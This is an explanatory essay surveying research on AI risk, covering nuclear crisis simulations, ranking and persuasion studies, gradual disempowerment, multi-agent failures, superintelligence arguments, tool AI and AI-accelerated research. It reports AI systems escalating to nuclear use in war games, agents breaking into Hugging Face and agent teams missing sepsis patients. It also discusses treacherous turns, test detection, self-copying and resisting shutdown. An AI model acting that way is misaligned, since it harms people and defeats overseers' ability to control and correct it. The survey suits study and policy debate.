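AI could speed up a crisis in less obvious ways. A model might overstate how certain the intelligence is when summarising it, or recommend a strike before diplomats have had time to talk. If each side knew the other's system responded within minutes, each would also have more reason to act first.

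In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave in such a crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, they chose an action on a scale from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but no model ever gave in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real crises usually have deadlines.

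These results are a good reason not to let such models make decisions about nuclear weapons, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a real crisis. No lives were at stake in the games, the models may have been imitating the thrillers and strategy books in their training data, and newer models might behave differently. Payne also had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts chose broadly similar strategies, but the models were sometimes more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers set up the game.

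No international treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. US policy, in a Pentagon directive updated in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't require a person to approve every target. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules after 13 years of discussion. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had wanted a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

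Automation in defence has so far caused individual deaths and some frightening false alarms. It has not caused a catastrophe, but the argument that it could is stronger here than in finance. Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI would only have to help persuade a few people, within a few minutes, that they were under attack.

### Ranking, recommendation and persuasion

Social media companies let software decide which posts billions of people see. The software typically predicts which posts a user will click on, share or reply to, and puts those at the top. Critics accuse such systems of spreading falsehoods, making people hate their political opponents and drawing some users towards extremism.

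The most serious accusation concerns Myanmar, where the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, out of the country from August 2017. Amnesty International argued in *The Social Atrocity* (2022) that Facebook's algorithms had amplified hatred against them. Facebook admitted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence. But the army did the killing, and people would have posted some of the same material under any ranking system, so it is very hard to tell how much difference the algorithms made.

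Experiments can isolate the effect of ranking, at least in calmer conditions. Before the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and other academics worked with Meta to switch thousands of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to one that showed the newest posts first (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). Over three months, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge, views on issues and feelings about the other party didn't measurably change.

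A companion experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, cut the content people saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. It also found no measurable effect on eight kinds of political attitude.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that changing the algorithm for a few months would make people less polarised, but they are less informative about what years of ranked feeds had already done. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* in 2024 that Facebook had made emergency changes around the election that reduced misinformation in its standard feed. The experiment therefore compared the newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual.

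A later experiment on X suggests another explanation for the null results. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 American users to a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became somewhat more conservative on several current issues, but those who switched away from it did not shift the other way. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the algorithm was switched off. Experiments that switch off an algorithm, as the 2020 ones did, may therefore miss effects it has already had.

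The posts an algorithm promotes can also affect how people feel about their political opponents. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign. After ten days, feelings towards the opposing party were about two points warmer on a 100-point scale when those posts were moved down, and about two points colder when they were moved up. The effect is small, and nobody knows whether it would last or grow.

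A chatbot can influence people more than a feed can because it can answer each person's objections. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in the UK. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than from tailoring arguments to the individual. The most effective approach was to fill the conversation with factual claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

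The participants were paid, and most voters won't spend ten minutes discussing tax policy with a campaign's chatbot. People also hear from opposing campaigns, friends and newspapers, which may cancel much of the effect. But elections can be close, and if one voter in a hundred switched from one candidate to the other, the gap between them would change by two percentage points.

Safeguards in this sector are weaker than trading halts. Facebook's emergency changes seem to have reduced misinformation, but the company chose when to start and stop them. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, though the X experiment suggests that leaving a ranked feed may not undo its influence. Controlled studies have shown that ranking and chatbots can shift opinions, usually by small amounts. Whether they have caused large societal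 harm is still disputed, and the claim that persuasion alone could cause a catastrophe is much more speculative.

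## Harm that adds up across many limited systems

Trading programs, missile batteries and social media feeds have each caused harm within one sector. Harm could also build up across sectors, even if each system involved would pass a safety test. A bank's loan software, an employer's hiring software and a ministry's benefits software might each be tolerable alone, but a person rejected by all three could be left with nothing to live on. If harm adds up like this across a whole society, a threshold applied to one system at a time could miss it.

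### A superintelligence made of services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that advanced AI could be a collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task and then stops, rather than a single mind. A translation service might draw on a lot of chemistry, history and psychology, because that knowledge improves translations, but it would only translate text. Other services would develop new services on request. Drexler calls the collection "comprehensive AI services" and thinks it could eventually do everything people might want from a superintelligence.

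This makes it less clear what a definition of superintelligence should apply to. The collection could outperform people in virtually all domains even if no single service did, and it might then count as what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Drexler also objects that Good's and Bostrom's definitions conflate competence with the ability to learn. A brilliant scientist who could no longer form new memories would still be brilliant, and developers routinely release AI systems that have stopped learning. In Drexler's collection, a translation service could be superhuman without learning anything new, and the service that trained it might be unable to translate.

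Drexler considers such a collection safer than a single superintelligent agent. Acquiring money or computers, or preventing people from switching it off, would not help a system whose only task is to translate one document. But Drexler warns that the services could help criminals, lead to disruptive or addictive products and make it easier to build a dangerous agent. An inspector might find each service harmless on its own and still know little about what people could do with all of them together. Unlike in Drexler's picture, developers have built general-purpose agents as well as bounded services.

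### How separate harms could break a society

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, one abrupt event, such as a superintelligence seizing power, ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. On the accumulative route, smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. This second route has four steps:

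1. Many AI systems each do limited damage, for example by spreading forged news reports or eliminating jobs.
2. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces.
3. The harms reinforce one another. A government might respond to unrest with more surveillance, which provokes more unrest.
4. Society becomes so fragile that a shock it could once have absorbed brings it down.

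Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forgeries have destroyed trust in the news, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust one another or their institutions enough to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

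Harms accumulate when they occur faster than people repair them. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of up to 100 units, and AI-related harms reduce that capacity by 10 units each year. If new laws, better security and retraining can restore 12 units a year, the harms don't accumulate. But if these measures restore only 8, capacity falls by 2 units a year, and no single year looks much worse than the one before. After 25 years, capacity is down to 50, and the country can no longer withstand a shock of 60 that it could have survived at the start.

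The story of 2040 is not a very good test of the idea, because its final shock, blackouts on three continents, could be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much the earlier damage matters. Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. Kasirzadeh replies that societies are now far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed by disrupting economies and supply chains worldwide. But societies also recovered from that disruption. Interconnection helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent.

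A second objection is that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and proposes a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share warnings. But Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so it is unclear what evidence would show those bodies that a society was close to one. The accumulative route is a plausible way for AI to cause large societal harm or make a catastrophe worse, but the case that it leads to existential catastrophe is much less developed.

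### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a society that keeps working but no longer needs people. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and thought. If AI replaced most of that work and thought, the dependence would end and deliberate steering would weaken too.

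Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and about 60% of GDP has long gone to pay for labour. Companies sell to people because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, less money would go to workers, and companies would have more reason to sell to automated companies. People might still grow richer. Suppose their spending started at 70% of the economy and grew by 3% a year while the whole economy grew by 10%. After 30 years they would be spending 2.4 times as much, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 10%. In a worse case, automated companies would outbid people for land and energy, and some people couldn't afford necessities.

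Culture has depended on people to spread it, which limits how harmful it can become. For example, a sect that persuades all its members to starve themselves will die out. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated. Kulveit and colleagues cite "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, as an early example. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the behaviour had spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

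States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state that lives on taxes from AI companies to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less need to please their citizens. This is their best historical evidence, because these governments really do depend less on taxpayers. But the effect is not inevitable, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also still need people to staff their police and armies, so they are an imperfect guide to a state that could automate both.

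Solving the problem in one system could make it worse in another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could keep buying what they needed. But they would then rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them for tax revenue.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which competition leads to a similar result. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and firms without it fall behind. The most automated firms trade more and more with one another because they can agree deals faster. Together they eventually mine, build and manufacture everything they need, forming what Critch calls the "production web". Software and robots replace most of their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

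Goods become so cheap that the companies are hard to challenge under competition law, which focuses on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing production at humanity's expense, everyone depends on them and nobody can shut them down. The companies eventually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

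Critch then changes the details of the story, but the ending stays the same because competition keeps pushing companies to automate. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports from companies, but countries with looser rules attract more companies and boom, so the strict countries relax their rules or lose influence. Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter much who is in front. Similarly, shutting down one company's AI would not help much if a rival took its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as making each system safe.

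The least convincing step in the story is the one from automation to disregard for people. A fully automated company could still have human shareholders, and if its software did what they wanted, they could tell it to stop destroying farmland. Critch assumes that the software's real objectives come from its training and are opaque, so the story depends on faults in individual systems as well as on competition.

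Even if the software obeyed them, the shareholders might not stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Millidge that owning capital does not preserve power during rapid technological change. England's landed aristocracy was rich when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. That is a good reason to doubt that today's shareholders would remain powerful, but it is weaker evidence that all human owners would lose power to machines, because the aristocrats lost theirs to other people.

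### How capable the systems would have to be

The three arguments depend on different levels of AI ability. Kasirzadeh's depends on the least, since forgery, surveillance and cyberattacks do not require AI that can do most human jobs. Gradual disempowerment requires far more capable AI. When earlier machines took over tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to other work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it might compete with people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

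They also write that the loss of influence could happen "without any single transformative advance". Both claims can be true if many small improvements add up to AI that can do most jobs. But once AI could do most paid work unaided at roughly human cost, it would be transformative by Karnofsky's detailed definition, however gradually it arrived. Critch's forecast also starts from AI with roughly that level of capability. In a 2024 post that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI "after it's developed" and become extinct as a result.

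None of the systems would have to be superintelligent, but a production web that ran mines, factories and laboratories without people might count as a collective superintelligence. If it did, the story would be a good argument against testing systems only one at a time, but not evidence that narrower systems are enough to end human control.

Less capable AI could still cause part of the harm. Even while most people still had jobs, a government might come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies and then pay less attention to voters. This could do society great harm, but people would have a much better chance of reversing it because workers could still strike and soldiers could still refuse orders.

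*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted while people gradually lost power. The objection is stronger against Kasirzadeh's scenario, because mass unemployment and a divided world economy could easily slow AI development before the final crisis. In the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues, the economy could keep booming and funding more AI.

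### Whether people could notice and reverse course

A slow process gives people time to object. Drexler also sees little competitive reason to hand the most important decisions to machines. A trading firm or an air-defence crew may have to leave split-second choices to a machine. But a cabinet deciding whether to go to war usually has more time and more to lose, and it can evaluate a machine's advice before following it.

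Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep their formal powers while relying on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. If checking the advice required another AI, the politicians would not really be in control. Whether this happens depends on how well people can still judge the advice. They probably can when results come quickly, as with a change to a bus timetable. Judging it is much harder for a pension reform whose effects take 30 years to appear.

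People might also notice the problem but fail to act. A country that accepted slower growth to keep people in charge could fall behind countries that did not. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own and taxing the revenue they generate, but regard these measures mostly as stopgaps. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

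This may be too pessimistic, since many countries have kept rules that cost companies money, such as bans on child labour. But workers and voters won many of those rules when employers and governments needed their cooperation. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI would erode that bargaining power, so limits would be much easier to introduce early.

Early action requires a way to measure the problem. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. None of these is a property of a single model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes gradual loss of control as a risk that no single agent or event causes. It concludes that managing this risk would have to happen largely downstream, by controlling how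 AI enters society and making sure that people can meet their needs.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Two studies from late 2026 tested whether groups of AI agents behave worse than one agent alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, and catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost target.

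Teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents produced programs that caught a proportion of cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did, missing about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models but only 1 and 5 points for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or even from the same team's results on another task.

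In the sepsis task, the main problem seems to have been that no agent took responsibility for the whole program. Teams tested it less often and were less likely to fix the harm they found. Once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for this behaviour, the estimated gap across all five models shrank from 24 points to 4. The explanation fitted the news task less well. The AI model that judged the agents' behaviour from transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its judgements. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give one agent the authority to fix any part of the program.

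In the second study, the agents worked for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) used 77 scenarios in which people's requests competed for something they shared, such as a clinic's calendar. It compared one agent acting for everyone with a group of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. These are the results for two Claude models in three of the four settings.

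| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | Separate agents (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| Queue for a software release | Value of released work, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84% / 74% | 71% / 65% |

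In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. With separate agents, the request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for that agent to act on it. Larger groups were also more passive. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

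Separate agents did not always do worse, and some of the problems were easy to fix. With better instructions, separate Opus 5 agents at the clinic succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the single agent without those instructions. In the computing task, adding a lead agent helped groups of every size, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that nobody can assume a shared workspace will have one.

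Groups can also fail because their members are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. In two models, groups wasted less capacity when each member received a different number as part of its input than when all nine received the same one. Both conditions used the same full set of numbers, and agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both. Tests of single agents would not have shown the difference. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that after a shared warning, similar agents kept avoiding a road that would have saved them time, while many people used it.

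### From small groups to a society

These experiments are good evidence that safe behaviour by one agent does not guarantee safe behaviour by a group, but much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment. The sepsis teams had nine members, and the largest clinic groups had only 52. The agents mostly wasted resources, missed patients or ignored requests. They did not take control away from people, and the researchers could start again after each run. None of the experiments lasted long enough to test whether damage accumulates over decades, or whether voters and courts would correct it.

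Poor coordination would also make some dangers less likely. A production web, for example, requires companies' agents to work together well enough to run an economy, which they could hardly do if they ignored one another's messages. But poor coordination is not a reliable safeguard, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face organised themselves by the hundreds.

In a society, these problems may be harder to remedy than to find. Within a country, a regulator could do part of the safety lead's job if it had the authority to look across sectors and intervene in any of them. No such authority exists between countries, where Critch and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to make limits on AI hardest to keep.

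## What superintelligence adds, and whether narrower systems stay narrow

In the incidents described so far, people could still respond. Knight Capital's staff shut down its trading program after 45 minutes, and investigators could work out what OpenAI's agents had done at Hugging Face. Those who see superintelligence as a separate kind of danger think it could permanently take away people's ability to respond.

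### The case for a distinct danger

Bostrom's definition leaves out motives, so the argument needs a reason why a superintelligence would resist people. His book's reason is that an AI will usually do better at whatever it is trying to do if it stays switched on, keeps its current goals, and gains money and computing power. For example, a machine built only to prove theorems would prove more of them if it had more computers and nobody turned it off.

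Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that developers cannot reliably choose a model's goals. Training rewards behaviour, and the goals behind that behaviour may not be the ones the developers wanted. For example, evolution rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food, yet people came to enjoy sweeteners with no energy in them.

People can often beat a narrower system by exploiting something it does badly. A superintelligence would have few such weaknesses, and it could change its methods as people changed their defences. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know how it would win. They compare it to a chess engine, whose moves a beginner can't predict even though the engine will obviously win. But a chess engine starts with the same pieces as its opponent. Even a perfect player loses with a lone king against a king and queen, and a superintelligence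 confined to one data centre might start at a similar disadvantage.

A superintelligence might not stay confined, because its behaviour in tests could be misleading. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and acts against people only once they can no longer stop it. If that is possible, years of good behaviour would be poor evidence of safety. Some current models show signs of detecting when they are being tested, one of the abilities a treacherous turn would require.

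Narrower systems depend on people, which limits what they can do. An AI that killed everyone with a pathogen would soon run out of electricity, since nobody would be left to run the power stations. A superintelligence could plan around this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it would first pay or persuade people to work for it, then build machines to replace them.

People would also have no chance to learn from failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on Earth but can't bring back for repairs. Suppose each attempt at making a superintelligence safe has an independent 10% chance of working. Engineers who could try again after every failure would have about a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 attempts, but only a 10% chance if the first failure killed them.

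Campaigners for a ban make a similar argument. Des Browne, a former UK defence secretary, points out in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that a nuclear weapon cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down. Before the first nuclear test, physicists calculated that the explosion was extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. Browne says AI scientists can offer no comparable reassurance. The lack of reassurance is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Narrower systems might also do some of the things Browne lists, since an agent does not have to be superintelligent to copy its files to another computer.

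The argument that there would be no second chance applies most specifically to superintelligence, and it depends on whether smaller failures come first. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to act instead of waiting for "another warning shot", which implies that there have already been some. Warnings are useful if later systems fail in similar ways, but they could mislead if developers trained away the misbehaviour they could see and left a system that was better at hiding it.

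### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, object that this case confuses intelligence with power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. A brilliant adviser with no budget, staff or keys has little power. People and organisations decide what an AI may do, so Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the risk to how it is deployed. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they predict that a growing share of people's work will be working with AI and controlling it.

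Narayanan and Kapoor also question the usual comparison between a superintelligence and an unaided person, because people get their power from tools, and those tools will include AI. A bank defending itself against an AI hacker would have its own models looking for intruders. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would have little advantage over trained people in two skills it would need to seize power.

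In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so an AI could be transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense and still be normal. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They expect AI's effects to take decades, because firms need time to turn a model into a useful product and then reorganise around it. Narayanan notes in a set of slides that passing the bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job.

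*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first giving it the right goals. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* argues that profit and competition between the United States and China will push companies past the obstacles to adoption. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, another critique, discusses an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI. Such a system would probably need to be nearly as capable as a person, and Kulveit and colleagues' worry about politicians who rely on AI advice would apply to the executives too.

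The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence for both sides. Nobody gave OpenAI's agents access to that network, so their hacking skill directly gave them power. But Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that poor containment was a failure of deployment. The results on AISI's hardest range are more of a problem for them. No defenders were watching the range, but poor security cannot explain the results. Intelligence and power are different things, but the more capable a system is, the more work it takes to stop it from turning its intelligence into power.

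### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) accepts that superintelligence is a distinct danger and asks which systems people could safely build instead. Aguirre describes AGI as the combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). Loss of control becomes likely when all three are high. Aguirre recommends "Tool AI", which can be very strong in one or two of these properties.

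Several systems discussed earlier fit the model roughly as follows.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Knight Capital's trading software | High | Low | Low |
| A language model that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra working as an agent | High | High | High in some domains |

In March 2025, Aguirre could still describe existing systems as lacking at least one of the three. That is much harder to say of GPT-6.2 Astra working as an agent. Such agents still have uneven abilities, but they are close to combining all three, which Aguirre wants developers to avoid.

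The model is a good guide to which systems might escape human control, but not to every major risk. Knight's software was neither general nor intelligent, and an AI system with no autonomy could still help a terrorist make a pathogen. Aguirre accepts that tools would be disruptive and need careful management, and argues that governments could handle these risks as they handle those of other powerful technologies.

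### An AI that explains but doesn't act

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a tool called "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It could be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals in the world, not even about what happens after it answers a question. One part would produce theories to explain what people have observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions.

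Scientist AI would also keep track of its own uncertainty. It would consider every plausible theory, and give each one a weight according to how well it fitted the evidence. Asked whether an action would cause harm, it would calculate:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(harm | theory, action), summed over the theories

Suppose one theory has a 95% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of harm, while another has a 5% chance and implies a 40% risk. The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 2.1%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1% and might approve something dangerous. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose and blocks any above a chosen level of risk.

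Building such a system would be hard. Nobody can list every theory about a complicated world, so the system would need a good approximation, and an approximation that left out the one theory predicting harm would underestimate the risk. Somebody would also have to define "harm". And a machine that answered every question truthfully would tell a poisoner which poison to use, unless the guardrail also covered the machine's own answers.

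### Superintelligence in one field

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft proposed a more commercial version in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He wants systems that greatly outperform people at particular problems, stay within limits and have little autonomy. His main example is "medical superintelligence", which is not superintelligence by Bostrom's definition because it excels in only one domain.

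Microsoft had already published a prototype. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from a medical journal into exercises in which the solver had to ask questions and order tests. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5% of them correctly when it ran on OpenAI's o3. A group of 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%, but they had to work without colleagues, textbooks or a search engine.

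But o3 is a general model. Microsoft's software had it play several doctors debating each case, so the system was specialised only in how people used it. Anyone with access to o3 could have used it for something else. A product can therefore be narrow even when the model inside it is general, so whether medical superintelligence would be as safe as promised depends on how well its owner guards that model.

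### Why tools become agents

The idea of building tools instead of agents is older than modern language models. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which recommends a route and leaves the driving to a person. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons.

There is economic pressure to turn tools into agents, because a tool's advice has no effect until someone reads it and acts on it. A trading firm that let its software place orders would beat one that had a person approve each order. Acting also helps a system learn. An agent can choose which experiment to run, which data to study and how long to think about a problem, while a tool is limited to what people give it.

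Events since 2016 have largely supported Gwern. Language models began as predictors of text, and developers soon gave them tools, memory and the ability to run for hours. Practice at tasks also made OpenAI's o3 far more capable than GPT-4o. But Gwern's argument is about incentives, and laws can change those. For example, airlines could save money by flying with one pilot, but regulators don't let them.

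A tool can do harm without becoming an agent. For example, the drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules had no goals and took no actions.

### Removing a dangerous skill

The argument that disaster does not require superintelligence assumes that a system can have the dangerous abilities without most of the others. Plans for safe tools assume that developers can keep the useful abilities and leave out the dangerous ones. The Chinese company Moonshot tested this on a large scale in October 2026.

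Moonshot planned to release its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with open weights. Users might remove the safeguards, so Moonshot tried to limit what the model learned. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. It then compared this model with one trained on the full data, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

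| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept more than four-fifths of the improvement over Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, and it scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. This fits AISI's view that hacking skill largely comes with programming skill.

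The change from the older model, K3, was large. British and American government institutes had found K3 far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking, though it did not refuse to help with such work (The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account of measuring and reducing this hacking ability unusually frank for a product launch. The reduction was also voluntary, and by Moonshot's own figures it put the model behind DeepSeek's.

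Removing knowledge may work better in biology. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained fairly small language models from scratch without text related to biological weapons. The models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text, and they resisted relearning the material through 10,000 steps of further training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. Virology depends on many specific facts that a programmer or a historian never needs, whereas hacking uses the same knowledge as ordinary programming. So whether a dangerous skill and general ability can each exist without the other seems to depend on the skill.

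### AI research as a special case

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about automated AI research mainly because it could lead to superintelligence. Automated research could also bring back a dangerous skill that a developer had removed. For example, a system that was good at AI research might design a successor that was good at virology, even if the developer had removed all of the first system's knowledge of virology.

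The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Growth in computing power doesn't explain this acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it.

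These figures are very uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

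If the estimate is right, AI must be helping researchers far more than twofold, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double that to four with the same growth in computing power, better methods have to contribute three, so researchers must improve them three times as fast.

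Finding better methods also requires researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power is fixed, progress rises with the square root of the work, so going three times as fast takes nine times as much work. New ideas also get harder to find, and Cotra settles on a very uncertain estimate of about ten times as much work. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and an overall speed-up of 1.4 times would give a little over three instead.

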